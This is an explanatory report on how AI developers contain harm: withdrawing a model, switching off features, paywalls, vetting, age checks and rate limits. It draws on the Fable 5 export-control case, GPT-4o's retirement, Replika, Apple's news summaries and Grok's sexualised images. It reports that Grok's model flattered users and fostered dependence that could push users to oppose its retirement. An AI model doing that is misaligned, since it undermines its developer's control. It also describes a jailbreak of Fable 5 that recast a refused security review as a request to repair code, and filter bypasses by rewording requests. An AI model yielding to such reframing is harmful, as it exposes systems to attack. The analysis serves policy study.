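*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day, with an additional classifier aimed at Amazon's technique. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable it there. The public had had access to the model for three days before the withdrawal, which lasted more than 18 days.

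### Was the withdrawal proportionate?

The government published little of its case. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says Lutnick's letter stated that officials feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Bloomberg, which also saw a copy, reported that the letter gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be true if the letter described a danger without offering evidence that it was likely.

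According to Fortune (2026), officials argued in private that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. They were not persuaded by Anthropic's claim that other models could do the same. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns. Another account quotes a senior White House official calling the controls "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

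Anthropic replied that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that this standard would prevent every leading developer from releasing a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has some weakness. The hundreds of millions are probably the people who could use Fable 5, since few can have come to rely on it in three days. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a process with clear rules and technical evidence.

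Anthropic's technical defence was that the bypass gave users nothing new. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 June but had left it out of its statement on the night of the order. All eight other models that Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

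If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from foreign intelligence services, which could have used Kimi K2.7 on their own computers. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only what the Amazon researchers had obtained, so they could not rule out that somebody might extend the technique. That possibility was a reasonable worry because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at exploiting software than all but the most skilled human experts.

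Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, assessed the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read it, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. The researchers had tested Fable 5 on software with known flaws and on new code in which they had planted others. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but complied when the researchers presented the work as a repair. They then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

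Moussouris considered this normal defensive work and argued that nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, reports that she thought the bypass was easy but that the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Her assessment is still not entirely detached, since Anthropic chose her as a reviewer and she signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

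Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, led that letter, which had 126 signatures when SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* appeared. The signatories called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*). If Moussouris was right about who had read the report, the other signatories were relying on descriptions of the bypass. Their letter is better evidence about rival models, which many of them used every day, than about the bypass. They also had an interest in getting a useful tool back.

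*Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, from the newsletter mtslive, takes a more sympathetic view of the government. It says it is very plausible that Fable 5 was much less risky than many open models, but gives officials some benefit of the doubt because they acted quickly on a warning from Amazon, which had reason to favour Anthropic. Two other facts complicate the government's position, though neither settles whether its technical concern was sincere or correct. Earlier in 2026, the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Export-control experts told Reuters that the rules do not cover remote access to a model, so the department may have lacked the authority for its order.

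After the suspension, Anthropic proposed four criteria for scoring jailbreaks, which help show where the disagreement lies. The scores in the last column are judgements based on public accounts, not Anthropic's own scores.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | The bypass of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Taking users far beyond existing tools | Low, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right |
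| Breadth | Working for many kinds of attack | Low in the known examples, but less certain beyond them |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needing little effort to produce an attack | Mixed, because the request was simple but the later steps were manual |
| Discoverability | Being easy for others to learn | Probably high once the press had described it |

Anthropic emphasised the low capability gain. An official who emphasised instead how easy the bypass was, and did not yet know how far it reached, could reasonably have wanted the model offline on Friday night. That reasoning supports a pause of a few days for testing better than a withdrawal from everyone for more than 18 days, unless the tests found something worse. The government has published no such finding. On the public evidence, the order looks disproportionate by the time it ended, though perhaps not when it arrived.

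### What people lost with GPT-4o

Fable 5 was withdrawn before many users could have grown attached to it. GPT-4o, by contrast, had been in ChatGPT for more than a year when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025. OpenAI replaced the older model as a product decision, not to contain an emergency, but users' reaction is still useful evidence of what they may lose when a developer withdraws an established model.

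When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company restored the model for paying customers in August 2025. In early 2026 it announced that API access would end that February, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). OpenAI could restore the model in August because it did not consider it too dangerous to run. A developer that had withdrawn a model for safety reasons would face the same complaints but could not respond by restoring it. O'Brien and colleagues predicted this kind of pressure.

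Some users felt they had lost a person. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study that grouped users' posts by theme, quotes one who had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others said the model had calmed them when they were depressed or anxious. These users found a fallback model unfamiliar and had to build a new rapport they had not asked for.

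*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared Japanese and English comments from the time of the switch. A Japanese user wrote of crying all morning and asked for the option to use the earlier model again. The English comments included similar expressions of loss, but also practical complaints that the new model reasoned badly or performed unevenly. The researchers selected these examples for clarity, not to show how common each kind of reaction was.

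The largest count comes from *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which sorted posts from the Keep4o movement by theme. Its percentages imply about 57,400 classifiable posts. Of these, 8,548 (14.89%) were mainly about people's experiences with GPT-4o, including companionship, creative work, practical help and loss. Another 8,787 concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company, and 5,566 concerned users' rights and AI governance. A further theme was how OpenAI handled the change, including the notice period, the speed of the retirement and whether a replacement was ready.

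These posts came from people who had joined or discussed a protest, so the percentages do not represent ChatGPT's users in general. People who preferred GPT-5, or never noticed the switch, had little reason to post. The protesters' complaints went well beyond the model's qualities. OpenAI could have reduced some of these complaints by giving longer notice and a choice of models. In an emergency, a developer can't give notice, but it can still explain the decision and have a replacement ready.

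Users may also be mistaken about what has changed. Many described GPT-4o's successors as cold or robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested such claims with a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models and concluded that their empathy had not changed. The users' distress is still real, since a person can miss a familiar style even if the replacement is equally empathetic by a clinician's measure. A developer therefore cannot expect good test scores for the fallback model to prevent that distress.

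The same paper cites a researcher who considered the attachment itself a safety concern, because a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. OpenAI had partly rolled back GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. If a developer had to withdraw a model because it encouraged unhealthy dependence, some of the strongest objections would probably come from the users it was harming.

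## What does switching off a single feature achieve?

If the harm comes from one feature of a product, the company may be able to turn off that feature and leave the rest running instead of withdrawing the whole model.

Suppose the pharmacy's app lets customers photograph a loose pill for the chatbot to identify, and one morning the chatbot starts naming the wrong drugs. If the engineers prepared for this, the app checks a setting called a feature flag each time a customer opens the chat, and shows a camera button only if the flag is on. An employee can then turn the flag off on the pharmacy's server, and the button disappears from each phone the next time the app checks. Nobody has to write or install new software, and turning the flag back on restores the feature.

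Switching off a single feature works only if the software can leave it out without changing anything else. A pharmacy could probably switch off the camera button in its chatbot this way, but not advice about pills, because the same model writes that advice and every other reply. To stop the advice, the pharmacy would need to add a filter or a new line in the system prompt.

Every app and website that offers the feature also has to check the flag. If only the app checks it, the pharmacy's website will go on accepting photographs, and so will any version of the app that predates the flag. It is safer for the server to check the flag too and refuse photographs from any source. That safeguard is not available when the model runs on the customer's own device.

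Apple, OpenAI and Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, each switched off one feature after complaints or a regulator's order.

| | Apple's summaries of news alerts | ChatGPT's discoverable chats | Replika's erotic role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | False headlines attributed to news outlets | Private conversations in search results | Sexual messages, some of them to minors |
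| Time to switch-off | At least 33 days after a false headline, and longer on most phones | Days after a press report | Apparently the day of a regulator's order, or soon after |
| What stayed available | Summaries of other notifications | The chatbot, and sharing by link | The chatbot, though many users found it changed |
| Return | Promised for a later update, with no date | None announced | After 49 days, for earlier users only |

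### News summaries on Apple's devices

Apple's notification summaries condense several alerts into one short text. In December 2024 the feature summarized a BBC alert as "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", though Mangione, the man accused of murdering a health-insurance executive, had not shot himself. Willison (2024) noted that it also turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested". The BBC complained to Apple, and Reporters Without Borders called for the feature's removal, according to ChannelNews' *Apple’s Controversial AI-Powered News Summaries Suspended*.

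Apple first promised a label identifying summaries, as iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment* reports. A label might have made readers more careful, but the headlines would still have been wrong. In mid-January Apple disabled summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its next phone software, iOS 18.3. Summaries of other notifications continued, now in italics, and the settings warned of possible errors, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025).

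Willison understood that a small Apple model running on the phone writes these summaries. If so, the alerts did not have to pass through a server where Apple could have stopped the summaries. Apple delivered the change as a software update, which reached testers first and other users only when they installed the finished version. Phones can also check a server for a flag that turns a feature off, so Apple either had no such flag for this feature or chose not to use it.

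The switch-off was fairly precise, since it covered the category in which a false summary damages a news outlet's reputation and misinforms many people at once. But it did not make the model better at summarising. The model could still make the same kind of error elsewhere, such as summarising a relative's message about a hospital visit as news of a death.

### ChatGPT conversations in search results

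ChatGPT users could share a conversation by creating a link to it. In 2025 OpenAI added a checkbox, "Make this chat discoverable", that let search engines list the shared page. A user had to share the link and then tick the box (Constantinescu, 2025, *OpenAI Pulls 'Make Chat Discoverable' Feature from ChatGPT to Safeguard Privacy*), but many people evidently ticked it without realising what it did.

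Fast Company found nearly 4,500 of these conversations in Google's results, according to The Washington Times (2025). Engadget's *OpenAI is removing ChatGPT conversations from Google* reports that some contained details that could help identify the person who wrote them. OpenAI initially defended the checkbox's label as "sufficiently clear", according to Fortune (2025). On Thursday 31 July, the same week as Fast Company's article, its security chief announced that OpenAI would remove the option. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls chat sharing tool after Google search privacy scare* reports that the company had disabled it by Friday morning.

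A confusing option, not the model's replies, caused the exposure, so removing that option for good fully fixed the problem for new conversations but did nothing for old ones. Search engines keep their own record of each page they list, and OpenAI was still working to get existing links removed after it had disabled the checkbox, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Is Pulling Shared ChatGPT Chats From Google Search*. Even removing every link from search results would not affect copies that strangers had already saved.

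Meta had the same problem in July 2026 with a feature that let people generate images from photographs on any public Instagram account. It was on by default, and account owners received no notification. Meta removed the feature on 10 July, three days after launch, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026). The quick removal limited the number of images, but people could keep the ones they had already made.

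### Replika and the order from Italy

Replika gives each user a chatbot that acts as a friend or, for subscribers who choose it, a partner or spouse. Subscribers could also exchange sexual messages with it in character, which users call erotic role-play. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) recount in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that the company strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play in every country, without warning users. The chatbots then responded to flirting with "let's change the subject" instead of flirting back.

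The regulator had reason to worry, since *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) describes complaints from Replika users that the chatbot continued sexual role-play after they said they were minors. According to The Decoder, Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said the company could not see how to offer an unfiltered chatbot that was also "really safe for everyone". Users replied that Replika's advertisements had promised sexual content.

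For some users, the feature was part of a relationship. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) describes Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker who was lonely during the pandemic and designed a chatbot called Lily Rose. Their friendship quickly turned into a romantic and then sexual relationship, which lasted three years. To someone like him, the chatbot's reply "let's change the subject" sounded like rejection by a partner.

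De Freitas and colleagues attribute such reactions to what they call identity discontinuity. Earlier psychological research found that people judge whether someone is still the same person mainly by traits such as morality and personality. A companion that was affectionate on Thursday and cold on Friday can therefore seem like someone else, even with the same name, face and memories.

A teenager who is attached to a chatbot might need protection from its sexual messages and still be distressed when they stop. The Debrief describes a study of 29 people who used Replika's romantic mode. Participants were as young as 16, and many regarded the chatbot as a spouse.

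Erotic role-play was also much harder to remove on its own than a camera button, because it was text from the same system that wrote everything else. Some users without subscriptions, who had never had access to it, said that their chatbots' personalities had changed too. TheGamer reports that one parent took the app away from a non-verbal autistic daughter, who had used it with filters already on, because she missed her "friend" too much. These accounts suggest that the removal affected more than sexual messages, but they can't establish what Replika changed, and the company may have adjusted its filters several times that month.

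### Measuring the reaction

To measure users' reactions, De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people from Reddit communities with "replika" in their names. They compared posts from January and the first days of February 2023 with those from the rest of February. They used software to classify each post's tone and main emotion, and a word list to find mentions of mental-health problems.

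| Measure | Before the removal | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental-health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The number of negative posts rose sixfold, but people were also posting four times as much. The share of negative posts, a fairer measure, rose from about 25% to 38%.

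The researchers checked whether this was a seasonal pattern. The average daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after 3 February 2023, but fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022 and by four points around an unrelated Replika update in June 2023. They express the gaps between these changes as Cohen's d, which divides a difference by the typical variation in the data. Values above 0.8 usually count as large, and these were 1.84 and 1.87. But the comparison is between days, and a community's mood varies less from day to day than one person's. The figures therefore show a clear change in the forum but don't measure how badly the typical user felt.

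Two of the researchers also read some of the posts. Of 100 that the software had labelled sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 60 linked it to changes in Replika. Of another 100 that seemed to concern serious mental-health effects, only 34 explicitly mentioned such problems, but in 32 of those the writer blamed the changes. The automatic labels therefore probably exaggerate how common distress was, but users who explicitly described distress nearly always attributed it to the update.

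Like the protest posts about GPT-4o, these probably over-represent people who minded the change. The study also did not measure the benefit to minors who stopped receiving sexual messages, so we can't tell from it whether the removal did more good than harm.

Comparing posts before and after an event cannot prove cause, so De Freitas and colleagues also ran an experiment with 320 users of companion apps. Some imagined an update that made their companion cold and uninterested in them. They scored an average of 51 out of 100 for mourning, or 39 if the company let them return to the old version. People who imagined no change, and had no such option, scored 8. The option to return had a moderate effect (d = 0.44). However, imagined grief may differ from real grief.

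Replika did something similar on 24 March, when it let people who had joined before 1 February restore their old chatbots, including the role-play. This helped users who had lost the role-play, but it also put any under-18s among them at risk again unless the new age checks worked, because a user's joining date doesn't indicate their age.

Similar reactions have followed other changes to AI companions. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 such changes using about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. It used communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa as comparisons to account for general trends. Language expressing anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts increased immediately after the changes. Reactions were stronger on most measures when a change removed or severely restricted something people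 used to maintain their relationship with the chatbot, even if the chatbot remained.

Do and colleagues included a change only if users had lost access altogether or there was evidence of a negative reaction, so the sample leans towards changes that went badly. Their software detects patterns of language in a community and cannot diagnose anyone.

Still, their wider list of 30 changes suggests that responders could give users more help. In 22 cases the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export old conversations, and immediate reactions in those cases tended to be worse on several measures. An emergency may leave no time for advance notice, but a company can still provide an export tool or mental-health contacts on the day, and say whether the feature is likely to return. Replika's users did not know why the role-play had gone or for how long, and Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok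 and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *“Death” of a Chatbot*, found that people's response to a loss depends partly on how final it seems.

### Asking for the same thing in other words

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, had been giving normal ranges for liver tests without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity. A reader with liver disease might have concluded that nothing was wrong. After an investigation by the Guardian, Google removed the summaries for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and a similar question about liver function tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) reports that neither search produced a summary in January 2026, two days after the Guardian's story on the removal.

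But slightly reworded questions could still produce an AI Overview, as the Guardian found and IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026) reports. An AI Overview is a separate box on the page, so Google could presumably have turned it off for every question about liver tests, or about health in general, though some useful summaries would have been lost. It instead blocked particular phrases, so the measure was precise but had poor coverage. The journalists tried only a few searches, so we can't tell from their checks how many people kept seeing misleading ranges.

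A flag has even less effect when the user can get the same material by typing. After Replika removed erotic role-play, De Freitas and colleagues found users discussing ways around the filter. When Google paused Gemini's pictures of people, users could still ask the app to describe a person in words. If the pharmacy removes its camera button, a customer can still type "small round white pill with a line across it, what is it?" The model may name the same wrong drug, with less information than a photo would give it. The pharmacy would have to block those questions too, and its filter would also stop some customers who only wanted to know whether they could cut a tablet in half.

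## Does limiting a feature to paying or verified users reduce harm?

Instead of removing the camera button for everyone, the pharmacy could keep it for customers who pay for home delivery. Fewer people would then photograph pills, so the chatbot would name fewer wrong drugs. The pharmacy would also have these customers' telephone numbers, so it could ring anyone who had received a wrong answer. But paying customers are no better than others at noticing a mistake. If only the pharmacy's own pharmacists could use the button, most wrong answers would do no harm, because a pharmacist would check the pill's markings.

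Limiting who may use a feature can reduce the number of users, make them easier to trace, or leave only people whom the company has reason to trust. Requiring payment reduces the number of users and makes them somewhat easier to trace, but paying is not evidence that someone is trustworthy. This matters most when the danger comes from users' intentions, as it did when xAI limited part of Grok's image tool to paying users in January 2026.

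### Grok's pictures of real people

Users of X could tag Grok under a photograph and ask for changes, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. In late December 2025, many users began asking it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that requests surged on 31 December, after Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

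Four analyses estimated how many of the images were sexual. Conger and colleagues, reporters at The New York Times, used one AI model to find women in the images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a research and campaign group, drew a random sample and scaled the result up to 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) used a Google model to classify images that about 8,500 users had requested, and confirmed the proportions by looking at 100 of the images. Researcher Genevieve Oh analysed one day of Grok's posts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

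| Estimate | Images examined | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1–7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 | 29 December–8 January | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children, or about 3 million over 11 days |
| Bouchaud | 20,000, collected without regard to content | 25 December–1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
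| Oh | Images posted in 24 hours | Early January | 85% were sexualised, or about 6,700 an hour |

The percentages differ partly because the researchers counted different things. The New York Times counted only women, for example, while the CCDH counted everyone and included people in swimwear. Oh's figures are harder to reconcile with the others because they imply about 190,000 images that day, while the newspaper's count averages about 490,000 a day. Her collection may have been incomplete, or she may have chosen a day with fewer images than usual.

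The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Even if the group classified every image correctly, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 because of chance variation in a sample of that size.

None of these counts directly measures how many people had refused consent. The CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the requests, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes. But Bouchaud found that 97.5% of the replies that tagged Grok, for any purpose, were to somebody else's post, so many of the people in the pictures had probably not asked for them.

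### The paywall of 9 January

Between 8 and 9 January, Grok began answering non-subscribers' image requests with a link to subscribe and a message that the function was for paying subscribers. CNN found that the restriction applied only when users tagged Grok in a post. Anyone could still use the "edit image" button on pictures on X, or generate images free on Grok's website and app.

The paywall probably reduced the number of images Grok posted in public replies. Conger and colleagues describe the reduction as significant but give no figure. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that verified users accounted for 22% of the images before the change and virtually all afterwards. If those users had continued at the same rate, and nobody had subscribed to get round the limit, the number of images would have fallen by 78%. That would still have left about 44,000 sexualised images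 of women a day at the early January rate, assuming subscribers asked for them as often as other users did.

AI Forensics also found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in its December sample to below 10% by 13–14 January. The paywall probably does not explain most of this fall. Removing non-subscribers reduces the number of requests, but it changes the share of sexual ones only if subscribers make such requests at a different rate.

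AI Forensics took the fall as a sign that X had added other safeguards. On 14 January, Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2026) reported in *Grok chatbot hosted on X platform said to be rejecting deepfake requests* that X had apparently stopped both free and paying users from using Grok to undress real people in images. A new filter or instruction that applied to everyone therefore explains the fall better than the restriction to paying users does.

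Later that day, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It kept the paywall for other images and added geoblocking where such pictures are illegal, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026).

### What testers could still produce

The new rule did not immediately cover every way of using Grok. On the afternoon of 15 January, free users could still change pictures with the edit button on X, according to Matthews (2026) in The Washington Times. Journalists at The Verge could still use Grok to undress people in pictures that day. Bouchaud told Wired that Grok's website would still edit an uploaded photograph to put the person in a bikini, and would generate nudity that Grok would not produce on X.

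Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok more systematically, using photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They told Grok that the people in the photographs had not consented, then asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests on 14–16 January and 29 of 43 on 27–28 January. In 31 of the 45 cases where it complied in the first round, the reporters had also warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every request when given the same or nearly identical prompts.

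Reuters could not determine whether Grok's lower second rate reflected a change to the model, a change of policy or chance, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. With so few requests, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The tests can't show how much abuse was taking place, because they measure how often Grok complied, not how many people were asking. Reuters found that Grok's public account had stopped producing the earlier flood of sexualised images. Conger and colleagues found that the account largely ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

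Desmarais (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that an overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. The group's brief did not explain how it chose the conversations, so they may not represent ordinary use of Grok. But the finding shows that people were still generating such material five days after X's announcement.

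By 19 March xAI had also restricted image generation on the website and app to subscribers. Months after the January pledge, Grok's website was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, and the companies removed them only after inquiries, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Some of these images may predate the wider paywall, so they are weak evidence about what subscribers did after it.

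A limit on new images does not remove old ones. Holyrood reported that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still online on 15 January.

### The charge of monetising abuse

Emma Pickering of Refuge, a British charity that supports victims of domestic abuse, called the January paywall "the monetisation of abuse". She accepted that it might slightly reduce the number of images and make users easier to trace, but objected that the abuse continued and X could now profit from it. A spokesperson for the British prime minister similarly complained that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service".

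X defended the paywall as a way to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. Subscribers have a payment card on file, which in principle gives X and the police a way to find them. Musk had already said that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

Tracing offenders is harder than this suggests. The deepfake expert Henry Ajder pointed out that people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). He also noted that offenders are identified only after Grok has made the picture. Pickering added that few cases of intimate-image abuse end in a conviction, so the threat of being identified deters people less.

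Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, said that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified, so having a card on file had evidently not deterred those users. It may have deterred others, but nobody can count the pictures they decided not to request. St. Clair also objected that the paywall left victims to report offenders and police to track them down.

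The accusation of profiting doesn't depend on how far the number of images fell. A 78% reduction would have spared many women, but X would still have been selling a feature that could undress the rest. X's best defence would be that it needed a stopgap until it could block revealing edits for everyone, which it announced five days later. But Grok was already refusing every non-subscriber who tagged it, so X could presumably have made it refuse subscribers too. That would have interrupted harmless picture requests for a few days, a minor disruption compared with tens of thousands of sexualised images a day.

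### Access for vetted security specialists

A developer can also ask users to show that they have a legitimate reason to use a dangerous function. OpenAI does this for computer security. A defender looking for a flaw to repair may ask the same question as an attacker looking for a way in, so a filter that blocks the question for everyone stops both.

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing a more selective approach with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a programme that uses identity and trust to decide who gets stronger security functions. In April the company added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer requests from vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

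Individuals can verify their identity through ChatGPT's website, while businesses can apply through their OpenAI representative, according to Botcrawl. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* explains that the company may also ask about an applicant's organisation, its security expertise and the defensive work it plans to do. OpenAI decides whether to approve an applicant by considering the risk, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen computer security more widely.

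The standard filters stay in place for approved users' ordinary work. In the current version of the programme, called Daybreak, an administrator must first enable looser filters for a particular user or project, according to OpenAI. In the Codex app, the user then switches on reduced refusals for a request. Someone who stole an approved account could probably do this too.

The checks exclude some people with honest reasons to want access, such as independent researchers who are unwilling to hand over identity documents. OpenAI may also limit customers who use "zero data retention", because it does not keep their requests and replies and so cannot look for misuse. A hospital that needs this arrangement to protect patients' records might therefore get less help defending its computers. Customers who reach the model through another company's platform may face limits too, since OpenAI knows less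 about who they are. If OpenAI considers an applicant's wider value, it could also favour a large software supplier over a school with one technician, even if the school has nobody else to find flaws in its systems.

OpenAI was stricter with Astra, its next major model. On 1 September 2026 it said that only a handful of partners would get the model's most advanced security functions (Fortune, 2026). With so few partners, OpenAI can learn more about each one and watch its use more closely than it could with thousands of applicants. But far fewer defenders benefit, and attackers may find flaws in the systems of organisations without access.

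Vetting can misjudge how someone is likely to behave, since even a real security engineer can misuse a model. The check also has to match the risk. Under the Fable 5 order, for instance, Anthropic needed to know customers' nationality rather than their competence.

Vetting also takes time, so a developer can't properly assess thousands of applicants on the evening a dangerous fault appears. But if it has already vetted some users, it can restrict the function to them within minutes and let their defensive work continue.

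### Keeping children out

Age checks usually protect users from the chatbot, while the limits on Grok and on security functions protect other people from its users. Whether users pay or mean well is irrelevant to protecting them from the chatbot. A 14-year-old with a parent's card and no wish to harm anyone may still be at risk from a chatbot that encourages dependence or discusses suicide badly.

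Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Families had sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' deaths or self-harm. Until the deadline, it limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day and said it would lower that limit. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with characters.

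The measure removed the function that worried parents and regulators, but it also affected teenagers who had used it harmlessly, for example to practise a language or write fiction. Some would have lost a character they were attached to, as Replika's users did in 2023. The notice period gave them time to prepare but left the chats open for almost another month. A company facing an immediate danger to children might not be able to justify that delay.

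An age limit works only if the company knows who is under 18, and children can easily type a false date of birth. Character.AI said it would combine its own age-estimation model with outside age-checking services. OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The software estimates age from the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, and other patterns of use. If the estimate is under 18 or uncertain, ChatGPT applies stricter limits on subjects such as graphic violence, sexual role-play and self-harm. The rest of the chatbot remains available, so an adult mistaken for a minor loses less access than on Character.AI.

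OpenAI's announcement of the rollout gave no error rates, neither the share of children whom the software treats as adults nor the share of adults whom it treats as children. Suppose a service has one million users, including 100,000 under 18, and its software recognises 90% of the children but mistakes 5% of the adults for children. It would leave 10,000 children without protection and restrict 45,000 adults, who would make up a third of all restricted users. As with a filter's threshold, a more cautious setting would protect more children but restrict more adults.

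If ChatGPT mistakes an adult for a child, the adult can get the limits lifted by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside checking company. In tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2024, age estimates from visa photographs were off by about three years on average, by one common measure. That is accurate enough to tell most ten-year-olds from adults but not a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, and selfies in poor light may be harder to judge than visa photographs. An identity document is more reliable, though some adults don't have one and a teenager might borrow a parent's.

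Collecting identity documents to verify users creates a new risk for people who did nothing wrong. The documents can leak, and users can't replace a date of birth or a face as they would a stolen password. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside supplier might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government identity documents, which the supplier had used to review age-related appeals.

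Collecting identity documents is riskier for a chatbot if someone can connect a document with the account's conversations, which may cover an illness, a divorce or a crime. A company can reduce the risk by having a separate checker confirm only that the user is over 18 and then delete the document. Users would still have to trust the checker to delete it, and people who discuss the most private subjects with a chatbot have the most reason to refuse to submit one.

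## How much do rate limits and account bans hold back?

A company can also leave a feature open to everyone but limit how much each person uses it. Suppose the pharmacy lets each customer photograph three loose pills a day. The chatbot will name fewer wrong drugs because customers will ask about fewer pills. But each wrong name is as dangerous as before, and someone clearing out a late parent's medicine cabinet will reach the limit within a minute.

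Software usually enforces a cap like this by keeping a counter for each account. It adds one for every request, refuses requests once the counter reaches the cap, and resets the counter after an hour or a day. This works only if the software can tell users apart. Where people don't have to sign in, it can count requests from each internet address instead, but a whole school may share one address and a single abuser may use several.

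A company can cap the length of a conversation, so that the user has to start a new one and the model no longer sees the earlier messages. It can also cap the number of users, typically with a waiting list, so that a fault reaches fewer people while the company is learning how the model behaves.

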